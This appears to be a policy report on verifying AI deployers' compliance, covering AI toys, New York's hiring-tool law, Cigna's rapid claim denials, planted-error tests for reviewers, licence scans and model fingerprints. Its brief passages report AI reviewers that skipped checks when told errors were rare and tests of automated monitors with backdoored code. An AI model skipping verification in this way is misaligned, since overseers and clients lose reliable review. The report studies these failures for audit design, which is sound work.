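PIRG suggested that FoloToy's claim might be false, according to Landymore's *Children’s Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them*. FoloToy might also have opened an account under another name, which seemed easy after PIRG tested how developers sign up. Or it might have used one of OpenAI's open-weight models or gained access through a reseller.

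Alilo's bunny supposedly ran on GPT-4o mini, but OpenAI told the technology site Ars Technica in December 2025 that it had seen no traffic from Alilo. Alilo may have named the wrong model, or its requests may have reached OpenAI through another company's account. PIRG could show that the bunny gave unsuitable answers, but not which provider's rules it had broken.

OpenAI could investigate such cases by running a covert test and searching its own records. For example, it could buy a Kumma, say an invented phrase to it, such as "the purple heron collects teaspoons", and search its own traffic for those words. A match would identify the account behind the toy, even if FoloToy had opened it under another name. If the toy reached the model through Microsoft's cloud, Microsoft might have to do the search. For a customer with zero data retention, someone would have to look for the phrase as the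 request passed through. We don't know whether OpenAI has tried this.

Google prohibits developers from using its AI in products for minors, so a toy advertised as using Gemini can itself be evidence of a violation. PIRG found at least five such toys. A tester can find them by reading advertisements, without buying a toy or provoking a bad answer, but Google would still need to confirm that the toys used its model.

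### Repeat tests in 2026

PIRG tested seven AI toys for its 2026 report. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) reports that two of them, the GoLabs AI Panda and the Alilo bunny, gave sexually explicit answers and told researchers where to find dangerous objects. The panda listed ten places to look for knives. As in the previous year, the toys' filters became less reliable as conversations continued.

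The result for Alilo is informative because PIRG had reported similar behaviour almost a year earlier. A single bad conversation might be due to chance or a fault since repaired, but a second failure after public criticism suggests that the company had not fixed the problem. It may still have changed the toy's model or filter in the meantime.

Shops responded faster than regulators. *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations* (Belsky, 2026) reports that Amazon, Walmart and Macy's removed the toys PIRG had flagged. A retailer can remove a toy because of what it says, without knowing which model it uses or whether the model or the toymaker is at fault. A tester who wants an AI provider to act has to establish much more than what the toy said.

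toynews-online.biz's *Cute Companions or Hidden Hazards?* (2026) reports that California plans to pause sales of AI chatbot toys for children under 16 from January 1. Such a ban would be easier to check than a requirement for an effective filter, because an inspector would only have to find one of the toys on sale.

### New York City's notices for hiring tools

Bad answers from a toy can show that a filter failed, but a hiring tool may leave the applicant nothing to test. New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, tries to make such tools visible. It covers software that uses methods such as machine learning to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement in hiring or promotion. Employers that use it must do three things:

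- have an independent auditor check the tool each year for bias by sex, race and ethnicity;
- publish a summary of the results on a website;
- tell candidates in the city that they use the tool and what qualifications or characteristics it assesses.

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students check 391 employers for published bias audits and notices. The students found audits from 18 employers and notices from 13, less than 5% in each case.

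It is tempting to conclude that the other 95% broke the law, but the study can't establish this. Some employers may not use such software at all. Others may use it in a way that the law doesn't cover. Under the city's rules, as DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains, a tool counts only if the employer does at least one of the following:

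- relies exclusively on its output;
- gives the output more weight than any other criterion;
- uses it to overrule a different conclusion, including one that a person has reached.

Finding no notice on an employer's website doesn't show whether the employer has broken the law, a problem Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". An employer doesn't have to publish an audit or notify anyone if its recruiter sees a software score for each applicant and gives it the same weight as work experience. It has to do both if the recruiter rejects everyone with a low score without reading further. The website of an employer that ignored this requirement could look identical to that of an employer that was exempt.

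There is no information on how much the recruiter relies on the software, which an inspector would also need to know to verify human review. An employer with careful recruiters may truly be exempt from the law, but one whose recruiters follow the software can claim the same exemption. Each employer first decides for itself whether the law applies.

A missing notice would be more informative if the notice rule covered more cases. The EU AI Act, for example, also requires notice to people when a high-risk system only helps make a decision. If an inspector knew that an employer used such a system, a lack of notice to candidates would be much stronger evidence of a violation.

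### The audit of the city's enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how New York City enforced Local Law 144 between July 2023 and June 2025. The city's consumer protection department reviewed 32 companies and identified one problem. State auditors reviewed the same companies' published audits and identified at least 17 potential problems.

The 17 are only potential violations, and the city disagreed that there was evidence of widespread non-compliance. These possible violations concern the contents of published documents, including the auditors' independence and the quality of their data and methods. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the city took the 32 companies from Cornell University and American Civil Liberties Union publications listing employers with published audits. Neither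 count therefore covers companies that published nothing, which were the great majority in the study of 391 employers.

This makes the difference between the two counts more worrying. Reading a published audit should be one of the easiest checks, because the evidence is public and the company has already accepted that the law applies to it. The state auditors found that the city had not followed its own formal procedure or consulted its technology office about possible violations.

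The state auditors also covertly tested the city's complaint system by calling its public hotline with complaints about hiring tools. Of these calls, 75% never reached the responsible department. An employee on one call told the auditor to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law. The city had relied mainly on complaints to find violations, so the small number it received is weak evidence of how many employers complied.

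The city agreed to adopt 10 of the state's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. Its staff will use interviews and demonstrations of hiring tools more often, which could help them determine whether a tool falls under the law. But Timko and Schmidt report that the city declined to create a process for finding violations without waiting for complaints. It also declined to investigate all the potential violations that the state auditors identified. So few violators are likely to face the penalties, which can reach $1,500 per violation per day.

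### Human review and unlisted products

Outside testers, like providers, can sometimes tell from the speed of a response that nobody reviewed it. Suppose a tester asks a health app whether she should double the dose of her medicine, and the app recommends it four seconds later. No qualified person could have evaluated the answer in that time. If the app runs on Claude, this would be strong evidence that the deployer had broken Anthropic's review requirement.

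A slow answer is weak evidence that the answer was reviewed, because a deployer can add a delay. Timing is also weaker evidence in hiring, where an instant rejection may come from a simple non-AI rule, such as one that rejects applicants without a work permit. A covert test can therefore reveal some missing reviews in products that give immediate advice, but it can't confirm that a review was done properly.

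The tester must also know that a product exists and be able to use it. Anyone can search the GPT Store's catalogue or buy a talking toy bear, but the software insurers use to assess claims isn't sold to the public, and a tester can't easily pose as an insurance company to get an account.

Even after finding a product, a tester may not know which provider's rules apply to it. PIRG learned that Curio's toys might use models from OpenAI and Perplexity only by reading the fine print, which listed companies that could receive children's data.

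## Evidence on whether human review takes place

The records of human review usually belong to the deployer or, in the hiring example, to the employer that uses the deployer's software. An auditor with access to them can check how long each review took and how often reviewers changed a recommendation. She can also ask other experts to repeat some reviews, or plant mistakes to see whether the reviewers notice. Anthropic requires a qualified person to review high-risk recommendations "meaningfully", so a list of names and approvals is not enough evidence.

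### Review times and the Cigna case

In March 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on how Cigna, a large US health insurer, rejected some claims. Its PxDx system compares the test or treatment on a bill with the patient's diagnosis. If the combination isn't on Cigna's list of accepted ones, the system sends the claim to a company doctor, who signs the denial. According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said submitting 50 denials took ten seconds.

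Cigna's doctors had the same role in PxDx as people who review an AI model's recommendations, although the system is much simpler than a modern AI model and Cigna (2025) denies that it is an "algorithm". Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and said it had built the system to speed up payment for routine screenings. In a court filing, the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), it called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and said its doctors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim.

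Whatever the true average, the number of denials limits how long the doctors can have spent on each claim. According to a company scorecard, one doctor denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. If she had worked on nothing else for 40 eight-hour days, she would have had less than ten seconds per claim. That may be enough to compare a code with a policy, but not to read a patient's records.

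Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. They said their insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary, and Cigna replied that its medical directors did decide. In its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the US District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected the idea that an algorithm could decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". The judge also reasoned that doctors could not oversee the system if they spent 1.2 seconds on each request. But the court had to treat the patients' allegations as true at that stage, so it made no finding about how long the doctors took.

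The judge dismissed the patients' claim for unpaid benefits but let some of them continue with claims for breach of duty and unfair competition. Three of the six patients could not continue because a Cigna medical officer stated that PxDx had not handled their bills, and they had no evidence that it had. Patients can't see an insurer's internal logs, so they may be unable to prove how it rejected their bills.

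The *Joint Stipulation* (2026) of August 12 left two named plaintiffs. According to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed later that month, Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and the court had scheduled the trial for November 2027. No court had yet decided whether the reviews were adequate.

Reviews that last minutes may also be too short. *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024) reported that Cigna tracked every minute its doctors spent on decisions, and that a dashboard listed four minutes for deciding whether to approve care in advance. Some doctors complained that they couldn't do the job well in that time.

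A faster review can be just as good or better. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested software that helps people check whether court files meet the requirements for a default judgment. The software raised their accuracy by 6.0% and cut the time they spent on each requirement by more than 25%. Review times are therefore most useful for identifying cases that were reviewed too quickly for anyone to have read them.

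### Working through 2,000 reviews a day

Suppose a deployer's log shows that four people review 2,000 job applications a day, or 500 each. In an eight-hour day, that leaves an average of about 58 seconds per review, or about 50 if breaks and meetings take an hour.

This is suspicious but doesn't prove that the reviews are inadequate. Perhaps 1,600 of the applicants lack a licence that the job requires, and a reviewer can confirm this in 15 seconds. Even without breaks, the team would then have 3.8 minutes for each of the other 400. To find out, an auditor would next ask for:

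- the times at which reviewers opened and decided each case, and which documents they opened, because an average can hide approvals in bulk;
- the four reviewers' working hours, qualifications and other duties;
- a demonstration of the review screen, to see whether it shows the full CV or only the ranking;
- the total number of recommendations the software made that day, which she could compare with the provider's usage records to find cases that skipped review;
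- every recommendation that a reviewer changed, with evidence that the change took effect;
- any speed targets or bonuses;
- a random sample of cases for other experts to review again.

*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that look like human control but provide little of it. It recommends testing whether reviewers have the time, expertise, evidence and authority they need. Several requests on the list serve this purpose. For example, a reviewer may spend a long time on each CV but has no real authority if her changes never reach the applicant.

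The log should also record mistakes found later. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes this for companies that use AI in their own research. For each output, they would record whether and how a person reviewed it, whether AI helped with the review, and any defects. They would then report how serious the defects were and how long it took to find them.

### Override rates and independent re-review

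The *override rate* is the share of recommendations that reviewers change. If it is close to zero, the model may be very good or the reviewers may be approving everything. A rate of 1% is just as ambiguous, as these two hypothetical products show:

| | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 1% | 10% |
| Share of those that reviewers correct | 100% | 10% |
| Override rate | 1% | 1% |
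| Final decisions that are wrong | 0% | 9% |

An auditor can distinguish the two products by drawing a random sample of final decisions from each and giving the original files to independent experts. In 300 decisions from each product, the experts should find about 27 errors for product B and none for product A. The auditor can then estimate what share of mistakes the reviewers catch. Product B's reviewers corrected mistakes in 1% of cases and missed them in 9%, so they caught 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%, of the mistakes.

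The experts should not see the AI's recommendation or the first reviewer's decision, since either could influence them. The auditor also needs to know how often qualified people disagree with each other. If two careful recruiters reach different conclusions about 9% of CVs, a 9% disagreement rate between the experts and the original reviewers is weak evidence of poor review.

The reviewer's independence from the company also matters. In the case that opened ProPublica's article, Cigna refused to pay for a patient's $350 vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial, but an outside doctor found that the test had been medically necessary, and Cigna eventually paid. One case can't show how often this happens, and appeals are a poor substitute for a random sample because few people file them. Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial.

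Re-review is less useful if the model rarely makes mistakes. If only one recommendation in 1,000 is wrong, a sample of 300 decisions will probably contain no errors, even if the reviewers approved everything without looking. Reviewers who do this would leave the deployer with no working safeguard if a software update made the model worse.

### Planted errors

Airports have the same problem because security screeners almost never see a real bomb. Many airports use *threat image projection*, which adds a stored X-ray image of a weapon or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag, typically for 1% to 4% of bags. If the screener presses the alarm button, the system reveals that the item had been added, and the screener checks the bag's image again without it. Otherwise, the system records a miss. EU rules require further training for screeners who detect too few of these images (Riz à Porta, Sterchi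 and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*).

In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analysed about 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to take real prohibited items through security. Screeners who detected more planted images also did better in the covert tests. A detection rate one standard deviation higher was associated with almost 50% higher odds of passing.

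But the planted images were easier to detect than the real items, which screeners found in 79% of covert tests. One reason may be that some planted images look artificial. When Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 images, 34% of the images appeared to contain a visual flaw or an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The share was 65% when the system added the threat to loose items in a tray and 8% when it added the threat to a bag.

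An auditor could test people who review AI recommendations in a similar way:

1. She prepares fictional applications based on real ones and has experts agree on the right decision for each.
2. She adds one mistake to some of the AI's recommendations, such as a claim that a nurse has no licence when the CV lists one.
3. The software puts these cases into the reviewers' normal queue, along with fictional cases that contain no mistake.
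4. It records each reviewer's decision and then withdraws the case so that nobody acts on it.

The cases without mistakes are necessary because a reviewer who rejected every recommendation would otherwise get a perfect score.

If 2% of the 2,000 daily cases in the earlier example were planted errors, each reviewer would see ten a day. After a week, the team would have reviewed 200 planted errors. If it had caught 150 of them, the auditor could estimate its detection rate at 75%, give or take about six percentage points. Comparing individual reviewers would take longer. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 images per screener were enough for a rough comparison. They recommended higher reliability for decisions with consequences for the screener, such as compulsory retraining, and reaching it took an average of 214 images.

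The auditor could also check whether reviewers tire. A 2018 newsletter from CASRA, a Swiss centre for security research, describes a study in which screeners with a high workload began to miss more planted images after ten minutes. The EU lets screeners inspect images for only 20 minutes at a time, according to *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, while the four reviewers in the example do similar work all day.

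*Known Good, Known Bad* (2026), a protocol for testing AI's scientific judgement, suggests comparing results under neutral conditions with results under an explicit audit. The same comparison would be useful for human reviewers. If reviewers catch 40% of planted errors in their normal work and 90% when an auditor tells them to look for errors, they know how to do the job but usually don't do it carefully.

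These tests still seem rare for people who review AI systems' work. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes planting flaws, such as code with a hidden backdoor, in the work of AI companies' own agents. It reports that Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, has tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's automated monitors this way, but it found no published test of the people who review what those monitors flag.

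### Experiments with people who check AI advice

To study what makes people miss an AI's mistakes, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 US residents to check ten carbon dioxide figures that an AI system had supposedly taken from company reports. The researchers randomly varied whether the first three figures were right or wrong, whether participants had to correct any figure they rejected, and whether they could earn a bonus for accuracy.

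Participants accepted more wrong figures when rejecting one meant extra work. The bonus had no consistent effect. People who had expressed scepticism about AI in an earlier survey caught more errors, and these attitudes predicted performance better than demographic factors did.

The first result affects how a deployer should keep records. An auditor would like written reasons for every override, but if reviewers must explain only their overrides, they have an incentive to approve. The deployer could avoid this by also requiring reasons for a random sample of approvals.

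*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US Military Academy with the general public. Participants made an identification themselves, then received advice from an AI and could change their answer. One group switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of cases, and the other did so in 9.0%. The rates may be higher in ordinary review, where people often see the AI's answer before forming their own opinion. A deployer could copy this design by having reviewers record a decision before seeing the recommendation. The log would then contain evidence of independent judgement, but the deployer would save much less time than it hoped.

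Reviewers' confidence is weak evidence that they checked the work properly. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 36 people overseeing an AI agent that wrote code. The participants felt confident but missed hidden defects because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of specific problems.

What reviewers believe about the AI may also affect how carefully they check its work. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested this in an experiment where the reviewers were apparently AI models rather than people. When reviewers were told that 3% of drafts contained errors, although the true figure was 30%, they looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, and a wrong figure reached the client in 22.5% of cases. When they knew the true rate, they looked something up in every review, and no wrong figures reached the client. If people react similarly, a deployer could weaken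 its own safeguard by telling staff that the model is almost always right.

Professional reviewers may do better than many experiments suggest. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice, and four without. Five of the nine used online workers who had no stake in the task and no knowledge of it. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts did a task from their own job. An auditor should therefore test the deployer's actual reviewers on their usual cases and workload.

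### Testing human oversight under the EU AI Act

European law can require more than a person's involvement. The EU's data protection law restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) argues that the test under this law is whether a person took part in the decision, whereas Article 14 of the AI Act requires effective oversight. Under Article 14, a high-risk system must be designed so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop it.

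*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways to check human oversight. An auditor might use a checklist to find out whether reviewers have been trained and warned about automation bias, and whether the system has a stop button. The auditor could also run an empirical test to measure whether reviewers detect and correct wrong outputs. This test costs much more than a checklist and requires expertise in psychology or user research. The auditor may also have to repeat it when the software or staff change.

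Checklists are likely to be more common than empirical tests because they are cheaper. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) matches the Act's oversight requirements with assessment methods, most of which check documents and procedures. The process that ProPublica described at Cigna might pass many such checks, since qualified doctors signed the denials. Langer and colleagues suggest adding an empirical test when the checklist gives no clear answer. Planting errors for reviewers to find would be one such test.

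Even then, the auditor would need to know what result is good enough. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant. A deployer whose reviewers catch 60% of planted errors could call this effective oversight, and the auditor would have no official threshold to check that claim against.

The Act's logging rules don't solve this problem. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that a log can be evidence of effective oversight only if it records what information the reviewer had and how that information related to the decision.

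### Access to records and ways to fake a review

A deployer can satisfy each of these measures without careful review:

| Measure | Access the auditor needs | How a deployer could fake a good result |
|---|---|---|
| Review times | Times and user actions for each case; staff rotas | Keep cases open longer, or delay the "approve" button |
| Override rate | All recommendations and final decisions | Have reviewers change a quota of unimportant cases |
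| Independent re-review | Complete files for a random sample | Leave bad cases out of the list, or add missing notes afterwards |
| Planted errors | Permission to add cases to the live queue | Warn reviewers, or insist on obvious errors |

Faking several measures at once is harder than faking one. An approve button that unlocks only after a delay produces plausible review times but doesn't help reviewers notice a planted mistake. Reviewers who change recommendations to meet a quota will change some correct ones, which independent experts can detect. However, an auditor the deployer chooses and pays may have reasons not to report such problems.

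The measures also differ in how much private information they expose. Review times and override counts need not contain anything about applicants or patients, so a provider could request them from many deployers. Re-review requires full CVs or medical files, which an auditor may have to read at the deployer's office. An auditor can plant errors in cases about fictional people, but someone at the deployer has to add the cases to the queue and could warn the reviewers. Spreading the cases randomly over several months would make a warning less useful.

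In the hiring example, the software firm could build logging and planted errors into its product and require its customers to use them. It could then compare customers and easily find an employer whose recruiters approved every ranking within five seconds.

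## Scans of what happens to conditions on downloadable models

The firm that sells hiring software could stop buying access to Claude and run an open-weight model, such as one of Meta's Llama models, on its own servers. Meta would have no telemetry, no account to close and little reason to trust an attestation from the firm's own hardware. Its conditions would remain only in the licence text that accompanies the weights. Researchers have scanned thousands of public software projects to find out how often they keep such licences.

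### Behavioural-use licences

Traditional open-source licences, such as the MIT and Apache licences, let people use software for any purpose if they keep the copyright notice and the licence text. A *behavioural-use licence* also restricts what people may do with the software. Responsible AI Licenses, an initiative that promotes such licences, says the restrictions apply to modified and repackaged versions too. So a company that takes a model under such a licence and trains it further on its own data must still follow them.

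These licences mostly prohibit uses rather than require safeguards. In *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption*, McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024) analysed 77 clauses from seven licences and found that nearly all banned a use, some with caveats. For example, one common licence bans medical advice, whereas Anthropic permits it if a qualified person reviews it. Many open-weight models therefore have no required safeguards to check. Llama 3, which has disclosure rules, is an exception.

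On Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, the share of licensed models using the most common type of behavioural-use licence rose from 1% in September 2022 to 24% in January 2024. In *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use*, McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025) later put behavioural-use licences at 12.1% and ordinary open-source licences at 61.5%. These must be shares of the almost 650,000 models that had a licence, because 61.5% of all 1.7 million models would be more than the total number with a licence. The number of models with behavioural-use licences therefore grew from about 42,000 to about 79,000, while their share halved. The two counts may have grouped licences differently, but some developers dropped their restrictions. For example, the Chinese company DeepSeek attached behavioural-use clauses to its V3 model and then released R1 under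 the MIT licence.

### From models to applications

Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, examined what happens to a model's licence when programmers use the model in an application. They worked in four steps:

1. They collected data on 1.6 million models from Hugging Face and selected the 9,112 that had more than 20 "likes".
2. They searched GitHub, a site where programmers publish code, for files in the Python language that contained the models' names.
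3. They analysed each file to confirm that the program actually loaded the model and didn't just mention it in a comment. This left 6,999 models and 136,375 projects.
4. They used a scanning tool to identify each project's licences and a set of rules to decide whether these were compatible with the model's licence.

The researchers knew both licences for 362,424 links between a model and a project, and counted 128,568 of them (35.5%) as violations. In 84.9% of the violations, the model had an AI-specific licence, the category that includes behavioural-use licences, and the project had a permissive one such as MIT. Someone who copies such a project may see only a licence that allows any use. Only 0.4% of the links from models with AI-specific licences led to a project with the same kind of licence.

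The 35.5% violation rate depends heavily on the rules used to judge compatibility. When Jewitt and colleagues applied European Commission rules that were not designed for AI licences, the rate fell to 3.2%. Their own rules require an application to include the terms of the model's licence, even if the application's code has a different licence.

This requirement makes sense for a project that distributes a copy of the weights, but it is more debatable for one that only names the model in its code. Running that code downloads the weights from Hugging Face, where the original licence may still be displayed. The scan looked for code that loads a model, so it didn't distinguish between the two cases.

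Most of the violations look more like carelessness than evasion. In 86.4% of cases, the researchers' software could suggest a compatible licence, so the programmer could have fixed the problem without changing the model. Jewitt and colleagues suggest that programmers choose permissive licences out of convenience and habit, and because they know little about licensing.

### Permissive-washing

Even the simplest licence conditions often disappear. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) traced 124,278 chains, each leading from a dataset to a model trained on it and then to an application. They call it "permissive washing" when something is labelled as free to use but doesn't include the documents that make the permission valid.

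For their main check, they selected the 28,724 chains in which the dataset, model and application all had an MIT, Apache or BSD label. These licences require anyone who redistributes the work to include the licence text and copyright notice. The researchers looked for both:

| | Number checked | Full licence text | Copyright notice | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 1,015 | 3.5% | 3.0% | 2.3% |
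| Models | 4,077 | 4.2% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| Applications | 16,408 | 91.9% | 76.4% | 74.2% |

The licence text was usually missing before any deployer downloaded the model. On Hugging Face, developers typically state the licence as a label on the model's description page, while GitHub users normally add a separate licence file. Large organisations did no better than individuals. Among 462 models and datasets from 15 prominent organisations, only seven had both documents.

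The researchers also checked 2,104 applications that used models that did have both documents. Only 121 of these (5.75%) kept the model's copyright notice. A program compared the texts, ignoring punctuation and capitalization, so an application that credited the model in different words would have failed the check.

None of the licences in this audit restricts how people use a model, so the audit didn't find any missing safeguards. But copying a text file is much easier than hiring qualified reviewers. If developers rarely copy the file, a provider can't assume that a deployer several steps down the chain has read its conditions.

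The audit covers only the 7.1% of Hugging Face models that name their training data, because the researchers could not trace the rest. Developers who document their data may also be more careful about licences, in which case compliance across all models would be worse than the audit found.

### Lost text and missing safeguards

A scan can show that the text of a condition is missing, but that is weak evidence of whether a deployer applies the safeguard. Suppose two companies build chatbots on a model whose licence requires them to tell users they are talking to an AI. The first publishes its code under the MIT licence and forgets to include the model's terms, but its chatbot identifies itself as an AI in every session. The second includes the full licence but presents its chatbot as a person, with a human name and an invented childhood. A licence scan would flag the first company and pass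 the second.

Jewitt and colleagues (2025) also report a preliminary finding that 81.5% of projects that use proprietary models through a provider's servers have permissive licences. The programmers are still bound by the terms they accepted when they opened their accounts, whatever licence they put on their own code.

In their 2025 paper, McDuff and colleagues call tools for tracking adherence to behavioural-use licences "severely lacking". Existing scanners can find code that comes with a particular licence but are less useful for detecting how people use that code. They suggest adding public channels for reporting violations.

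Researchers could adapt the scanning method to look for some safeguards. Besides searching for code that loads Llama, they could check whether the same project calls a filter such as Llama Guard. A call would be evidence that the published code includes a filter, though the company might have switched it off in the product. The scan might also fail to detect other filters that a company uses. It could look for an AI notice in the interface code, but it couldn't establish whether a person reviews the output.

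A scan of GitHub would miss a commercial product unless the company had published the relevant code, and companies don't publish the code for most commercial products. In March 2026, the company Cursor launched Composer 2, a coding model built on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to Recording Law's *AI Model Licensing*, Cursor didn't credit Moonshot. *Software Licensing Beyond the Source Code* (Yuskeselieva, 2026) argues that cloud services make this problem structural, because the licence still applies but customers can't see which model they are using.

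### Whether providers can enforce the terms

A provider that discovers a violation may be unable to do much about it. Henderson and Lemley (2024) argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that many of the restrictions in AI terms of use may be unenforceable in US courts.

Ordinary software licences get much of their force from copyright. Copying a program without permission is normally illegal, so a developer can grant permission on certain conditions and sue people who ignore them. Henderson and Lemley argue that model weights probably have no copyright. US copyright protects human expression, and although developers choose the data and the training method, an automated process determines the numbers in a model. The weights may also be purely functional, and copyright doesn't protect methods of operation. Without copyright in the weights, a provider can't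 enforce its conditions by withdrawing permission to copy them.

The provider could still sue for breach of contract, but a contract binds only those who agreed to it. Meta makes people accept its terms before they download Llama from its official page. Other people then upload copies elsewhere, sometimes without the terms, and someone who downloads one of those copies hasn't agreed to anything. The lack of licence texts found in the scans could therefore weaken a provider's legal position as well as its influence on deployers.

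Even a valid contract may be unenforceable, because federal copyright law overrides some state-law claims, including contract claims that would create a private substitute for copyright. US courts disagree about which contract claims it overrides. One federal appeals court rejected a claim by Genius, a lyrics site, that Google had breached the site's terms by copying transcriptions, while another has held that a simple contract between two parties is generally enforceable.

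Henderson and Lemley knew of no provider that had gone to court over responsible-use terms. Meta did send takedown notices to sites that hosted unofficial copies of an early Llama model, but it gave up as the copies spread and some recipients contested the notices.

The best reply to Henderson and Lemley uses points they concede. Their argument is most persuasive against terms that stop people from copying a model or competing with its developer. A duty to tell users that they are dealing with AI concerns how a deployer treats other people, so a court is less likely to see it as copyright in disguise. A company that clicked "accept" on Meta's page may well have a binding contract, and its lawyers may prefer compliance to a long lawsuit even if they expect to win. This reply is fairly convincing for an established company that downloads the model from the official source, but not for an anonymous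 developer with a re-uploaded copy.

It is still legally unsettled what rights a licence can grant if a model has no copyright. A reviewer raised this question about a proposed model licence in *For Approval*, an August 2026 discussion on an Open Source Initiative mailing list.

Legislation can avoid part of the problem. California's AI Transparency Act requires providers to put a hidden mark in AI-generated content and to require in their licences that licensees preserve the system's ability to add it. If a provider learns that a licensee has disabled this function, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must then stop using the system. Henderson and Lemley doubt that the licence term will be effective, but the duty to stop comes from the Act itself, so it should not depend on whether the weights are protected by copyright. The provider still has to find out which product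 no longer adds the mark.

### Tracing a model to a product

A *fingerprint* is a secret behaviour that a developer adds to a model before releasing it. For example, a provider could train its model to answer the meaningless question "What does the copper owl owe?" with "eleven lanterns". If a product later gave that answer, it would be strong evidence that the product used the provider's model, since an unrelated model would be very unlikely to give it. This test works when the deployer runs the model on its own servers, unlike a search for a phrase in usage records.

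Deployers often change a model before using it, and the fingerprint has to survive this. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, lists four changes that developers of fingerprints should test: further training (fine-tuning), storing the weights less precisely, removing some of them, and merging the model with another. Results for fine-tuning vary widely by method:

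- *EverTracer* (2025) reports that the success rate of one earlier method, HashChain, fell to nearly zero after fine-tuning on ordinary instruction data. A second method gave inconsistent results, while EverTracer's own fingerprints remained reliable.
- *FPEdit* (2025) reports a success rate above 95% after fine-tuning on 69,000 financial examples.
- *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) reports that nearly all fingerprints survived in models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, and slightly fewer in smaller models.

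These results are promising, but each comes from the developers of the method it evaluates. *Prompt2Fingerprint* tested only ten fingerprinted versions of each model. Even if all ten kept their fingerprints, the true failure rate could be as high as 26% at 95% confidence.

A finished product is also harder to test than a bare model. A homework app may refuse to answer a fingerprint question about copper owls, and software that returns only a score from 1 to 10 can't give the secret answer. Once a question becomes public, deployers can block it, so a provider would need many fingerprints and should reveal as few as possible. Every downloaded copy normally contains the same fingerprints, so a match identifies the model but not who downloaded it.

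A match could still solve the toy testers' problem of finding out whose licence applied. If a talking toy ran on a fingerprinted open-weight model, a tester could identify the licence by asking the toy the secret question. She would then have to test the toy's filter separately.

An *output watermark* is a detectable pattern in the text or images that a model produces, such as a slight preference for certain words. It lets an investigator examine a product's existing output without access to the product. But if the software that runs the model adds the watermark, a deployer with its own copy of the model can switch it off. Developers can train a watermark into the weights instead, though further training may weaken it.

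In 2025, McDuff and colleagues thought that fingerprints and watermarks might eventually help to track violations, but that viable methods for tracing models and their outputs were lacking. Henderson and Lemley note that many researchers doubt whether anyone can reliably identify AI-generated content. Short texts are especially difficult because they contain few word choices for a detector to analyse. A three-sentence rejection letter would probably be too short to reveal which model wrote it, and a watermark in the letter wouldn't show whether a model had ranked the applicant's CV.

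## Pollution and factory audits: field experiments and failed certificates

A provider that can't inspect thousands of deployers could ask each one to hire an independent auditor and send in the report. Industrial plants and clothing factories have used such audits since at least the 1990s. The best evidence on whether the reports are accurate comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where researchers had other experts measure factories' pollution again after the auditors left.

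### The audit market in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat introduced yearly audits for plants likely to pollute heavily, because government inspections seemed to have failed. Each plant hires and pays an audit firm. The auditors visit for about a day in each of three seasons, measure pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and report to the plant and the state's pollution regulator.

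The rules are strict on paper. Audit teams need technical degrees and must renew their certification every two years, and a firm can audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. The regulator can decertify a firm that files inaccurate reports and can close a plant that breaks pollution limits.

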